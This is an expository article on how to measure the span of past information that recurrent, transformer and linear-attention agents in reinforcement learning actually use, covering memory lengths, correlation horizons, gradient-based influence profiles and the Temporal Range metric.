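# Measuring how far back in time recurrent and transformer agents use information

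## Why some agents need memory and where they keep it

In machine learning, an agent is a program that, at each step, receives information about its surroundings and chooses an action. It may steer a robot, play a game or do office work on a computer. If the information from the present step is enough to choose well, the agent needs no memory. But often the right action depends on information that arrived earlier. Researchers have several ways of measuring how much earlier, and the results can disagree.

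Suppose a robot sees a cup lowered over a cube, beside other identical cups. The cups change places while the cube stays covered, and the robot then has to lift the cup that hides it. By then its camera shows the same row of cups wherever the cube is, so it has to remember what it saw earlier. *MemJev* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces its memory system for robots with this task. *RoboMME* (Dai, Fu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 16 simulated robot tasks in which identical observations can follow from different histories and call for different actions. Two of the tasks have containers that swap places, and their episodes last 348 and 400 steps on average. The robot has to remember the cube's position for fewer steps than that, because an episode also includes watching, waiting and moving the arm. Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues (2026) make this point about a similar benchmark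 in *MIKASA-Robo-VLA*.

### Partial observability

OpenAI's *Part 1*, the first chapter of an online introduction to reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), defines a state as a complete description of the world and an observation as a description that may leave things out. An environment is fully observed if the agent's observation contains the whole state, and partially observed otherwise. The policy is the rule that turns what the agent has observed into an action. For the agents discussed here, the policy is a neural network, and training sets its adjustable numbers, called weights. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, and the return is the sum of the rewards the agent collects during it. Later rewards usually count for less, because a reward $i$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^i$ before it is added to the sum, with $\gamma$ between 0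 and 1.

Many agents also compute a value estimate, a prediction of the return from the present moment on. The estimate can depend on memory as much as the action does. With three cups, a reward of 1 for picking the right one and no discounting, the value is 1 for a robot that has kept track of the cube and 1/3 for one that has to guess, even though both see the same picture.

Environments differ in how much they let an agent observe. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes three versions of the game Battleship. In the least observable version, the agent learns only whether its last shot hit, so it has to remember where it has already fired. In the middle version, each observation is a grid of all past hits and misses, so memory adds nothing, even though the agent still does not know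 where the ships are. The third version also shows the ships. The gap between partial and full observability is much smaller in old Atari video games, where a single frame is a partial observation but researchers usually treat four consecutive frames as complete.

The standard formal version is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines it as a tuple $(S, A, T, R, \Omega, O)$. $S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions. $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $R(s,a)$ is the expected reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. These four describe a fully observed problem. A POMDP adds $\Omega$, the set of possible observations, and $O(s',a,o)$, the probability of receiving observation $o$ after action $a$ has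 led to $s'$. In the cups example, the state includes the cube's position, and $O$ gives every image the same probability whichever cup covers the cube.

An ideal agent in a POMDP can replace its old observations with a belief state, which gives a probability for each possible state of the world. It updates this belief from its last action and newest observation. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a corridor of four squares in which the third is the goal and the other three look alike. The agent starts with the belief (0.333, 0.333, 0, 0.333). It tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise takes it west. If there is no square in that direction, it stays put. When it does not see the goal after this step, its belief becomes (0.1, 0.45, 0, 0.45). After a second such step, the belief is (0.1, 0.164, 0, 0.736). These four numbers contain everything useful in the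 agent's past, so a further record of actions or observations would not raise its expected reward. In a shell game with three cups, an agent that followed the shuffle would have a belief something like (0, 1, 0).

### Recurrent networks and gates

A recurrent network has the same step-by-step form as the belief update, except that training determines what the summary contains. Write $x_t$ for the input at step $t$, meaning the observation and often the previous action too. The network carries a fixed-length list of numbers from step to step, the hidden state $h_t$, and updates it by

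$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t).$$

Another part of the network computes the action from $h_t$. After three steps, the state is $f(f(f(h_0, x_1), x_2), x_3)$. This expression still includes the first input, $x_1$, and the state is the same size after three thousand steps as after three.

*Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling* (Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) gives the plain version as $h_t = g(Wx_t + Uh_{t-1})$, where $W$ and $U$ are weight matrices and $g$ squashes each number into a bounded range. The network recomputes its entire state at every step, so old content survives only if the weights happen to reproduce it.

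Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, introduced a unit that keeps its content by default. Their LSTM has memory cells, and each cell passes its content on to the next step with a weight of exactly 1. An input gate, a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes at each step, scales how much new content enters. An output gate scales how much of the cell the rest of the network can read. On artificial tasks their networks learned to bridge gaps of more than 1,000 steps. The later version in Chung and colleagues adds a forget gate $f_t$, so that the cell follows

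$$c_t = f_t c_{t-1} + i_t \tilde{c}_t,$$

with $i_t$ the input gate and $\tilde{c}_t$ the new content. Small differences in the forget gate matter a great deal over a long episode. If nothing new enters, a gate held at 0.99 leaves 1.8% of the original content after 400 steps, and a gate held at 0.999 leaves 67%.

The gated recurrent unit (GRU) has no separate memory cell. It updates its state by $h_t = (1-z_t)h_{t-1} + z_t\tilde{h}_t$, where a single update gate $z_t$ controls both how much of the old state to keep and how much new content to add, so adding more always means keeping less. A reset gate controls how much of the old state goes into computing the new content $\tilde{h}_t$.

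### Attention, the cache and linear attention

A transformer does not have to squeeze the past into a list of fixed length. For every token (a piece of text or of an image), each attention layer computes two vectors, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, and stores both in what engineers call the key-value cache. At step $t$ the layer also computes a query $q_t$, compares it with all the stored keys, and returns a weighted average of the values:

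$$o_t = \sum_i w_i v_i, \qquad w_i \propto \exp(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d}),$$

where $d$ is the length of a key and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. Later input never rewrites a stored entry. The key and value from the moment the cup came down are the same 400 steps later, provided they are still in the cache.

A transformer can attend directly only to the past input in its context window. In robotics this window is usually short, because images take a lot of computation to process. Among the systems that Cherepanov and colleagues survey, OpenVLA receives one image, RT-1 six and RoboVLMs sixteen. At their benchmark's ten steps per second, sixteen images cover 1.6 seconds.

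Linear attention is a compromise between the two designs. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, showed that attention without the exponential turns into a recurrent network. The reason is short. If the weight on each value is just the product $k_i \cdot q_t$, the output is $\sum_i v_i (k_i \cdot q_t)$, which equals $\left(\sum_i v_i k_i^\top\right) q_t$. The sum in brackets does not involve the query. The layer can therefore add it up as tokens arrive, in one matrix $H_t$, and discard the separate keys and values. Current models also let the matrix fade, and *SinkState* (2026) gives the resulting rule as

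$$H_t = \alpha_t H_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad y_t = H_t q_t,$$

with $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1. The price is interference. Keys of length 128 allow at most 128 directions at right angles to each other, and once there are more keys than that, a query for one value brings back bits of others. A variant called the delta rule first multiplies the old matrix by $I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top$, where $\beta_t$ lies between 0 and 1, then lets it fade as before and adds the new value at strength $\beta_t$. If $\beta_t$ is close to 1 and the key has length 1, this erases whatever the matrix held under that key before the new value goes in. An agent could use such a rule to replace "left" with "right" under a key that stands for the cube's position.

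State-space models such as Mamba-2 follow nearly the same equations. *Streaming Recurrent Memory* (Elsayed, Pham and Mahmood, 2026) distinguishes two kinds. In some, the matrix that carries the state forward is the same at every step, so how much an input has faded depends only on its age. In others, the matrix depends on the current input, so two equally old observations can fade by very different amounts, depending on what came after them.

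Many recent language models use both a recurrent state and a cache. In *Joint KV-Cache and Recurrent-State Quantization in Hybrid Linear-Attention LLMs*, Shin (2026) calculates the size of each for Qwen3.5-4B, which has 24 linear-attention layers and 8 ordinary attention layers. The recurrent matrices hold about 12.6 million numbers, whatever the length of the text, while the cache grows by 16,384 numbers with every token. The two are the same size at 768 tokens, and at 100,000 tokens the cache is 130 times as large. Park and colleagues use a similar combination for the cups. Attention covers the last eight frames, and anything older can affect a decision only through a recurrent state of fixed size.

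### What training lets a network learn to keep

Training adjusts the weights to reduce an error, so it needs to know how the hidden state would change if a weight $W$ changed. The weight acts on $h_t$ directly, and it also acts through every earlier state. Backpropagation through time adds up all these routes. In the notation of Elsayed and colleagues,

$$\frac{dh_t}{dW} = \sum_{j=1}^{t}\Big(\prod_{i=j+1}^{t} B_i\Big) J_j,$$

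where $J_j$ is the direct effect of the weight on the state at step $j$, and $B_i$ describes how the state at step $i$ depends on the state one step before. The computation has to store every past input and state, and its cost grows with the length of the episode. (The long product also tends to shrink towards zero or blow up, which is the difficulty Hochreiter and Schmidhuber designed the LSTM to overcome.)

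The usual remedy is truncation, which keeps only the terms from the last $T$ steps. *Real-Time Recurrent Learning using Trace Units in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) credits the method to Williams and Peng in 1990, and according to *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) it is still the standard way to train recurrent agents. The designer has to choose $T$ in advance, which is difficult because a good choice depends on the environment and on how the agent explores it, and a larger $T$ makes the gradient estimates noisier.

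A network whose state is a single number shows the effect of truncation. Let $h_t = h_{t-1} + w x_t$, starting from zero, and let $x_1 = 1$ if the cube goes under the left cup and 0 if it goes under another. All later inputs are 0. In a left-cup episode, the state stays at $w$ from the first step on, so it holds the cue. Suppose the robot lifts a cup at step 300 and $T$ is 50. The full derivative of $h_{300}$ with respect to $w$ is 1. The truncated derivative includes only the inputs from step 250 onwards, which are all 0, so it is 0. If $w$ starts at 0, it stays there, and the network never begins to store the cue. If some training episodes are short, with the lift at step 20, they can move $w$ away from 0. The same network will then carry the cue for 300 or 3,000 steps, even though no gradient covered that many steps in training.

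So $T$ limits how far back the model can learn directly from the error, but the resulting memory may reach further. Elsayed and colleagues note that truncation can make learning "myopic", though the state may still preserve older information. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) provides evidence of this in language models too. Truncated backpropagation was among the training methods that helped on tasks where the model had to relate tokens further apart than its training context.

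Park and colleagues sent the gradient back through every state to the first frame, without truncation. This was feasible partly because their memory takes in one frame every 16 control steps, so an episode of 400 steps has only 25 updates. They also chose half of the automatically generated training questions about a task's progress so that the event that determined the answer was at least eight frames back, outside the attention window. Transformers have a simpler version of the limit that truncation imposes. Attention connects the output directly to any token in the training segment, however old, but tokens before the segment contribute nothing to learning.

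### Why the architecture does not settle the question

A network's design limits how far back an agent can use information, but a trained agent may use a much shorter span, partly because of its training tasks. Dai and colleagues note that a policy that receives only the current observation does well on most earlier robot benchmarks, so training on them does little to teach a network to use a long window.

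An agent can also have the right input and fail to use it properly. In a filmed trial in *Streaming Visual Memory for Generative World-Action Models* (2026), an operator hid a block under a cup, then moved the block and hid it again. The robot's policy received the full history, including the second hiding, but the robot lifted the cup used for the first hiding. Another policy, with only a window of recent frames, lifted an empty cup after a ten-second pause, as one would expect. These are single trials picked to illustrate failures, so they do not show how common either error is.

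Recurrent states can also reach less far back in practice than they could in principle. The state of a linear-attention layer takes in every token, so it could contain traces of the whole input. In *Just Let Linear States Forget the Distant Past*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) rebuilt these states in hybrid language models from only a recent part of the input. Two Qwen models kept more than 99% of their average quality on two long-text benchmarks, while OLMo-Hybrid-7B kept 95.9% on one and 91.4% on the other. Anything the recurrent states held from the distant past therefore made little difference to the Qwen models' scores, although the models could still access old text through their ordinary attention layers, which kept complete caches.

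A tiny state can be enough for an entire episode. A construction from Elsayed and colleagues can track a cube hidden under one of several cups exactly. The state has one number per cup, with a 1 for the cup that covers the cube and 0 for the rest. When cups $i$ and $j$ trade places, the state is multiplied by $I - 2uu^\top$, where $u$ has $1/\sqrt{2}$ in position $i$, $-1/\sqrt{2}$ in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. With three cups and a swap of the first two, (1, 0, 0) becomes (0, 1, 0). The state still contains a single 1 after ten thousand swaps, and it never stores an image. Training may not find such a solution, and some architectures rule it out. The usual delta-rule layers keep $\beta_t$ below 1, but this swap needs a value of 2.

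One therefore has to examine the trained agent itself. According to *Quantifying Memory Use in Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Range* (2025), research on memory in reinforcement learning has mostly focused on building mechanisms, and fewer studies measure how much past information agents actually use.

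## What it means to use old information

Saying that an agent remembers something from 400 steps ago can mean several things. The network may still have access to the old observation. Its internal activity may contain enough information to work out what the observation was. The agent may act differently because of the observation, or the task may be impossible to do well without it. Evidence for one of these is often poor evidence for another.

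*When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Ma and colleagues, 2023) describes a small maze called the Passive T-Maze. The agent starts at the left end of a corridor, where a sign shows whether the reward lies above or below the junction at the far end. Nothing later in the maze repeats the sign. In a ten-step episode, the agent sees the sign at step 1, moves right nine times, and turns at step 10. A correct turn gives a reward of 1, and each step that leaves the agent behind schedule subtracts 1/9. The best policy has a return of 1. An agent with no memory can only guess at the junction, so it averages 0.5.

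### Available, stored, used, required

An observation is available if the architecture still allows it to influence the present decision. For a transformer, this depends on the length of the window. The sign is available at step 10 if the window covers at least ten steps, counting the present one. A recurrent network has no such cut-off, and Ni and colleagues treat its context as unlimited. But a network can lose the information in an available observation. Suppose the sign is a red or a green light, both equally bright, and the network's first layer turns images into shades of grey. The frame with the light is in the window, but no later computation can recover the light's colour.

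An observation is stored if one could reconstruct it from the internal state. The measure is reconstruction accuracy at lag $k$: train a decoder to predict the observation $o_{t-k}$ from the state $h_t$, and compare it with a decoder that receives only the present observation. (Without the comparison, any scene that changes slowly would look like memory.)

The result depends on how good the decoder is. Eberhard, Muehlebach and Vernade (2025), in *Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Memory Traces*, study a state that moves part of the way towards each new observation $y_t$:

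$$z_t = \lambda z_{t-1} + (1-\lambda)y_t.$$

Two different finite histories provably never produce the same state $z$, provided that $\lambda$ is a rational number between 0 and 1 and the vectors that encode the observations are linearly independent. With exact arithmetic, one could therefore recover the entire past. But after nine steps the sign contributes only $(1-\lambda)\lambda^9$ to the state, which is 0.039 for $\lambda = 0.9$ and 0.001 for $\lambda = 0.5$. A decoder whose input has noise of about 0.01 can detect the sign at $\lambda = 0.9$ but not at $\lambda = 0.5$.

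An agent can also store the sign and ignore it. Let one number in the state hold the sign, and let the weights from that number to the action be zero. The decoder is right every time and the agent still turns at random. To find out whether the agent uses the sign, one has to replace the old observation, keep everything after it fixed, and see how the action probabilities change:

$$I_k = \mathbb{E}\big[d\big(\pi(\cdot \mid o_{1:t}),\ \pi(\cdot \mid o_{1:t} \text{ with } o_{t-k} \text{ replaced})\big)\big].$$

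Here $\pi$ is the policy, and $d$ is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 (same probabilities) to 1 (no overlap). With two actions, $d$ is the size of the change in the probability of either one. The average is over decisions and replacements. The memory horizon at threshold $\delta$ is the largest $k$ for which $I_k > \delta$.

If a second copy of the sign is added at the junction, an agent trained in the original maze may still follow the first sign. If it does, changing only the first sign makes it turn the wrong way, so $I_9 = 1$. The task no longer requires memory, though, because an agent could read the sign at the junction.

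How much memory a task requires depends on the best return that any policy with a short history could get. Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs*, look for a policy $\pi^m$ that depends on only the last $m$ steps and satisfies $V^* - V(\pi^m) \le \varepsilon$, where $V^*$ is the best expected return with the full history. The memory demand of a task at tolerance $\varepsilon$ is the smallest $m$ for which such a policy exists. In the original maze, it is 10 for any $\varepsilon$ below 0.5, which corresponds to a lag of 9 because $m$ includes the present step. The demand does not depend on what a given agent does, so it is still 10 for the agent with greyscale vision, which fails in the maze.

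### The memory lengths of Ni and colleagues

Ni and colleagues define four memory lengths. Each is the smallest number of recent steps, counting the present one, that can stand in for the full history:

- The reward memory length is the number needed to predict the expected reward for the present action.
- The transition memory length is the number needed to predict the next observation.
- The policy memory length is the number on which a policy's choice of action depends.
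- The value memory length is the number needed to predict the return that follows an action under a given policy.

The reward memory length, for example, is the smallest $n$ for which $\mathbb{E}[r \mid h^{(n)}, a]$ equals $\mathbb{E}[r \mid h, a]$ for every history and action. Here $h$ is the full history, $h^{(n)}$ is its last $n$ steps, and $r$ is the reward that follows action $a$. In the ten-step maze, all four lengths are 10 for the best policy because the final reward depends on a sign from step 1.

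Their main theorem concerns optimal policies that use as little history as possible. For these, the policy memory length is at most the value memory length, which in turn is at most the larger of the reward and transition memory lengths. The first bound holds because an agent that can work out the value of every action from the last $n$ steps can also pick the best action from those steps. The second holds because the values depend on future rewards and observations, so they need no more history than the reward and transition rules do. For other policies, the second bound can fail. If an agent unnecessarily lets old observations affect its actions, those observations help predict what it will do next, and therefore affect the value too.

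The theorem gives an upper limit, and the real requirement can be much smaller. In Repeat First, a task from the POPGym benchmark, the agent earns a reward whenever its action matches the first observation. Episodes can last 831 steps, and the reward memory length is the whole episode. Yet the policy memory length can be 2, because the history includes the agent's own actions and the agent can repeat its last one. Its actions carry the information from step 1 forward. A single random action would lose that information, whereas an agent that had stored the first observation could recover. This strategy fails in the Passive T-Maze, where the agent has exactly enough time to reach the junction and turn, so it cannot use a step for an action that encodes the sign.

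A memory length also leaves out how much an agent has to remember. Ni and colleagues acknowledge that their lengths ignore the number of bits and the effect of noise. *Divide-and-Remember* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measures the amount with the conditional mutual information $I(a_t; h_t \mid o_t)$, which is how much information about an expert's action the history adds to the present observation. In one of the paper's examples, a robot watches a video in which a cube is either picked up or pushed, and then has to move a cube the same way. The scene in front of the robot is identical after both videos, so if both are equally likely, the history adds one bit about which method to use. The history also adds one bit at the junction of the T-maze, both for a corridor of ten squares and for one of a thousand.

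### The correlation horizon

Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents*, start from pairs of moments instead: an event, and a later decision that depends on it. If the event begins at $t_e$ and ends at $t_e + \Delta t$, and the decision comes at $t_r$, the correlation horizon is

$$\xi = t_r - t_e - \Delta t + 1.$$

They compare this with the agent's context length $K$, the number of steps it can process at once. If $\xi \le K$, the decision calls for short-term memory, and if $\xi > K$, for long-term memory. A transformer that sees all 1,500 steps of an episode needs only short-term memory in this sense. A recurrent network takes in one step at a time, so they give it $K = 1$, and everything it remembers counts as long-term. (Ni and colleagues, as noted, treat the context of the same network as unlimited.)

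If the steps of the ten-step maze are numbered from 0, the sign appears at $t_e = 0$ and lasts a single step, so $\Delta t = 0$. The turn comes at $t_r = 9$, which gives $\xi = 10$, the same as the memory length of Ni and colleagues. A transformer would need $K$ to be at least 10 to solve the maze without some additional mechanism. Yu and colleagues don't count the present step in their memory length, so they would get 9. Anyone comparing published figures has to check for this difference.

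The two approaches give different answers when an event lasts longer. Suppose the sign is a lamp that can flash at steps 0, 1 and 2, and the agent should turn up if the number of flashes is odd. Then $\Delta t = 2$ and the correlation horizon is $\xi = 9 - 0 - 2 + 1 = 8$, but the policy memory length is still 10. A window of eight steps contains only the last of the three steps at which the lamp can flash, which is not enough to tell odd from even. The correlation horizon can understate the window an agent needs because it measures the time since the event ended.

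A set of correlation horizons gives more detail than a single memory length. In Autoencode, another POPGym task, the agent watches a deck of 52 cards and then names them in reverse order. It names the last card one step after seeing it and the first card 103 steps after. Counting both the step when a card is seen and the step when it is named, the horizons are 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 104. The memory length of Ni and colleagues reflects only the first card, which the agent must remember longest. The set also shows that a window of 20 steps is enough for the last ten cards.

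Cherepanov and colleagues also trained two agents to imitate successful runs of a T-maze and then tested them on other corridor lengths. The Decision Transformer failed once the corridor was longer than its context window. The LSTM agent, when trained on short corridors, succeeded on much longer ones, but it did not learn reliably from long episodes. At a training length of 300, it succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 100% for the transformer, and at 600 and 900 its success rate collapsed. Testing only at the training length would therefore have made the transformer seem to have the better memory.

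### Why no agent has a single memory horizon

The memory horizon depends on the threshold. Suppose that replacing an observation $k$ steps old changes the probability of an action by $0.9^k$. The horizon is then 21 at a threshold of 0.1, 43 at 0.01 and 65 at 0.001. But for an agent that chooses its turn based on the sign in the ten-step maze, every threshold below 1 gives a horizon of 9.

Memory demand has the same problem. Kara and Yüksel (2020), in *Near Optimality of Finite Memory Feedback Policies*, proved that the loss from using a short window falls exponentially with its length if the belief about the hidden state forgets its starting point fast enough. Jordan and Kamgarpour give an explicit bound for a world with $S$ hidden states, where any state can follow any other with probability at least $\alpha$ and each observation has probability at least $\beta$ in every state. Their bound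 on the loss from the window is

$$\frac{4(1-\rho)^{m-1}}{(1-\gamma)^2}, \qquad \rho = S\alpha\beta,$$

for rewards between −1 and 1. With two states, $\alpha = \beta = 0.3$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, it drops below 1 at $m = 32$ and below 0.1 at $m = 43$. These are upper limits, and a much shorter window might do. The T-maze falls outside the theorem because the reward never changes sides during an episode. There a window of nine steps is no better than a window of one.

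How far back an agent uses information also depends on which output one examines. Suppose a delivery robot earns points at every step but receives the total only at the end. It has 5 points so far, and its two available actions would add 3 and 1, so their values are 8 and 6. The agent has to remember its past deliveries to predict either value, but the first action is better by 2 whatever happened before. Ni and colleagues prove more generally that the best policy needs no memory if the final reward is a sum of terms that each depend on one step, and the next observation depends only on the present one and the action. *Quantifying Memory Use in Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Range* similarly reports that networks' value estimates often depend on older observations than their actions do. Someone who measured only the value estimate could easily overestimate how much memory the policy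 uses.

Finally, the horizon depends on which situations are sampled. If the maze episode continues for 90 steps after the turn, and only the present observation matters from then on, 91 decisions have an observation nine steps behind them but only one depends on it. So $I_9$ is 1/91, or 0.011, and a threshold of 0.05 would miss the memory. Taking the maximum over decisions instead of the average would avoid this, but then a single unusual decision can determine the result. The definitions of Ni and colleagues are similarly strict because they must hold for every possible history. If the junction has its own sign in all but one episode in a thousand, the policy memory length is still 10, although an agent without memory would lose only 0.0005 of return on average.

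Cherepanov and colleagues found this effect when they trained a transformer agent on MiniGrid-Memory, where it has to look at an object and later turn towards a matching one at the end of a corridor. With correlation horizons that varied from 7 to 22, the agent did well with a window of either 22 or 14 steps, but the agent with the 14-step window failed when they fixed the horizon at 22. The shorter horizons in the mixed test had hidden this limit. If all the horizons from 7 to 22 were equally common, an agent with no memory beyond 14 steps would still be right 75% of the time, because half the episodes would fit in its window and it could guess right in half of the rest.

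### Horizons that look forward

An agent's planning horizon is how far ahead it considers consequences when it acts. This depends partly on the discount factor $\gamma$. A reward 50 steps ahead counts for 0.5% of its size at $\gamma = 0.9$ and for 61% at $\gamma = 0.99$. An agent can plan far ahead without any memory, as a chess program can from the current position.

Ni and colleagues call the corresponding property of a task its credit assignment length. This is the smallest $n$ for which the best action earns strictly more total reward over the next $n$ steps than every worse one, in the least favourable situation that an optimal policy meets. In the Passive T-Maze it is 1, because a wrong move reduces the reward immediately. In the Active T-Maze, the sign is one square to the left of the start, so the agent must first walk away from the junction. In a ten-step episode, the sign is eight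 steps old at the turn, about as old as before. But the first move doesn't affect the rewards until the last step, so the credit assignment length is 10.

Ni and colleagues estimated both lengths by hand for a range of tasks. These five tasks show that almost any combination of the two can occur. In Umbrella Length, a single choice at the start determines the final reward and stays visible. Episodic MuJoCo is a set of simulated robot control tasks in which the agent receives all of its reward at the end.

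| Task | Longest episode | Policy memory length | Credit assignment length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive T-Maze | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1 |
| Active T-Maze | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Repeat First | 831 | 2 | 1 |
| Umbrella Length | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Episodic MuJoCo | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

Ni and colleagues then trained LSTM and transformer agents on both mazes. In the passive version, transformers succeeded at every length from 50 to 1,500, while LSTM agents began to fail at 250. In the active version, both kinds failed at 250. Because the transformers could remember a sign for that long and did reach the junction, Ni and colleagues conclude that they had trouble learning that the first step to the left was worth taking. Cherepanov and colleagues prefer to treat memory and credit assignment as a single kind of dependency across time. That seems a mistake when measuring memory, because failure in the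 active maze would then look like forgetting.

A third quantity has a confusingly similar name. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, define the effective horizon as a measure of how hard a task is to learn. They imagine a simple learner that tries every sequence of $k$ actions, follows each with $m$ runs of random play, and keeps the action with the best average result. With $A$ possible actions, the effective horizon is

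$$H = \min_k\,(k + \log_A m_k),$$

where $m_k$ is the number of runs the learner needs to find an optimal policy at least half the time. For an episode of $T$ steps, it then needs $T^2A^H$ steps of experience. With three actions, $k = 1$ and $m = 9$, $H$ is 3, and an episode of 50 steps takes 67,500 steps to learn.

Laidlaw and colleagues computed bounds based on the effective horizon for 155 fully observed environments. None required memory, yet they differed enormously in how hard they were to learn. The effective horizon also differs from a planning horizon. In one of their examples, every good action earns a reward. Moving all these rewards to the end of the episode leaves the effective horizon just as short, because random play still reaches the end and reveals which first action was better.

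Evaluators of AI systems also report how long a task a system can complete, usually as the time a skilled person would need for tasks the system completes with a 50% success rate. This time alone is a poor measure of memory. A software repair that takes a person a day may need only a short memory horizon if the code and test results always show what remains to be done. A person could get through the 1,500-step T-maze in a few minutes at a keyboard, but could not reliably choose the correct turn without remembering the sign.

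## Measuring influence by gradients

Computing $I_k$ from the previous section requires replacing old observations and running the network again each time. Derivatives can estimate influence with less computation. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, can compute how an output would respond to a tiny change in an earlier observation, with the weights and all other inputs held fixed. One backward pass covers all the earlier observations. However, derivatives describe tiny changes, and the differences that matter to an agent are often large, such as a sign that points up instead of down.

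Let $y_s$ be the network's output at step $s$ and $x_t$ its input at an earlier step $t$. The derivative

$$J_{s,t} = \frac{\partial y_s}{\partial x_t}$$

is a table of numbers called a Jacobian. It has a row for each number in the output and a column for each number in the input. To get a single number per lag, researchers usually take the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The influence profile of output $s$ is $\|J_{s,s-k}\|$ as a function of the lag $k$.

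The choice of output matters because profiles computed from probabilities can show the least influence where the agent's action is most certain. Suppose an agent at the junction of the T-maze turns up with probability $1/(1+e^{-8x})$, where $x$ is 1 if the sign pointed up and −1 if it pointed down. Replacing the sign changes this probability from 0.9997 to 0.0003, but the derivative of the probability at $x = 1$ is only 0.003 because the probability is already close to its maximum. The derivative of the logit $8x$, the raw score from which the network computes the probability, is 8.

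### Why gradients vanish or explode

The calculation is simplest in a linear recurrent network, $h_t = Ah_{t-1} + Cx_t$ with output $y_t = Qh_t$. An observation enters the state through $C$, the matrix $A$ then acts on it once per step, and $Q$ turns the result into an output. So

$$\frac{\partial y_t}{\partial x_{t-k}} = QA^kC.$$

*WaveSSM* (2026) derives the same form for state-space models with fixed matrices. The exponent is lower by one because the input enters the state one step later.

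If the state is a single number and $Q = C = 1$, the influence at lag $k$ is just $A^k$. At lag 50 this is 0.005 for $A = 0.9$ and 117 for $A = 1.1$. It stays constant only if $A$ is exactly 1 or −1 (in size, for −1). With a larger state, the eigenvalues of $A$ determine how the profile behaves at long lags, but the start of the profile can look quite different. Take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 10 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

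Both eigenvalues are 0.5, but the effect of the second number on the first at lag $k$ is $10k \cdot 0.5^{k-1}$, which is 10 at lags 1 and 2 and still about 0.2 at lag 10.

In a nonlinear network, the chain rule gives a product of $k$ different matrices, one per step, each depending on the state at that step. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) analyses this product for plain recurrent networks. Each factor combines the recurrent weight matrix with the slopes of the squashing function, which are at most 1 for tanh and 1/4 for the logistic function. If the weight matrix multiplies every vector's length by less than 1 (for tanh) or 4 (for the logistic function), every step shrinks the gradient, which then vanishes exponentially. The gradient can explode only if the matrix multiplies some vectors' lengths by more than this, and even then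 it may not, because the actual slopes may be far below their maximum.

The same product appears in backpropagation through time, so these results were originally about why recurrent networks are hard to train. They also describe what a trained network's influence profile can look like. *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proves that the influence of an input on the output of a state-space layer falls at least exponentially with lag if the layer multiplies its state by factors strictly between 0 and 1. Its plots for Mamba models of several sizes show this decay before and after training.

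In *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) found a much slower decline. They measured influence by differentiating the log-probability of the next token with respect to earlier tokens. Influence fell roughly as a power of the distance, with an exponent between one half and two thirds. With an exponent of one half, a token 1,000 positions back has a tenth of the influence of a token 10 positions back. Between a fifth and a third of the total influence came from more than 512 tokens back. Influence declined in the same way in models without attention, including Mamba.

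These findings on Mamba look contradictory, but a network can contain many rates of forgetting. If the retention factors $a$ of its units are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their average influence at lag $k$ is

$$\int_0^1 a^k\,da = \frac{1}{k+1},$$

which is a power law even though every unit forgets exponentially. In a finite network the slowest unit eventually dominates, and the decline becomes exponential again. This may be why the two results differ, though differences in what the researchers measured could also play a part.

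A slowly falling profile does not guarantee a useful memory. If the state is a running sum, $h_t = h_{t-1} + x_t$, the gradient is 1 at every lag, but the state is the same after the inputs 1, 0 as after 0, 1, so it does not record their order. *Temporal Rank in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Dobson and Ragni, 2026) measured this kind of loss by placing the Jacobians for all past inputs side by side in one matrix and computing its stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. The stable rank roughly counts the independent directions in which past inputs can move the state, and it is 1 for the running sum.

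One experiment used networks with 200 numbers in the state, run for 100 steps. When the recurrent matrix was orthogonal, meaning it preserves the length of every vector, the gradient norms stayed fairly even across lags, but the stable rank still levelled off well below 200. A separate test required networks to reproduce ten symbols after a long run of blanks. With 100 blanks, the orthogonal network came close to solving the task during training but then fell back to the level of guessing. With 250 blanks, it never did better than guessing. A network that shifts each input into its own part of the state solved both versions.

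Large gradients at long lags can be equally misleading. Dobson and Ragni trained a plain recurrent network to add two marked numbers from a sequence. Its gradients rose sharply for inputs more than about ten steps old, but it failed the task. The old inputs strongly affected the state without helping the network find the answer.

### Temporal Range

A profile has a value for every lag, which makes it awkward to compare many agents. Lafuente-Mercado, Rus and Rusch, in *Quantifying Memory Use in Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Range*, reduce it to one number. They take a window of $T$ steps from a run and give each observation the weight

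$$w_t = \frac{1}{T-t}\sum_{s=t+1}^{T}\|J_{s,t}\|,$$

which is its average influence on the later outputs in the window. Temporal Range is the average lag under these weights:

$$\hat\rho_T = \frac{\sum_t w_t\,(T-t)}{\sum_t w_t}.$$

There is also an unnormalised version, the numerator alone, which grows with the strength of the influence as well as its age.

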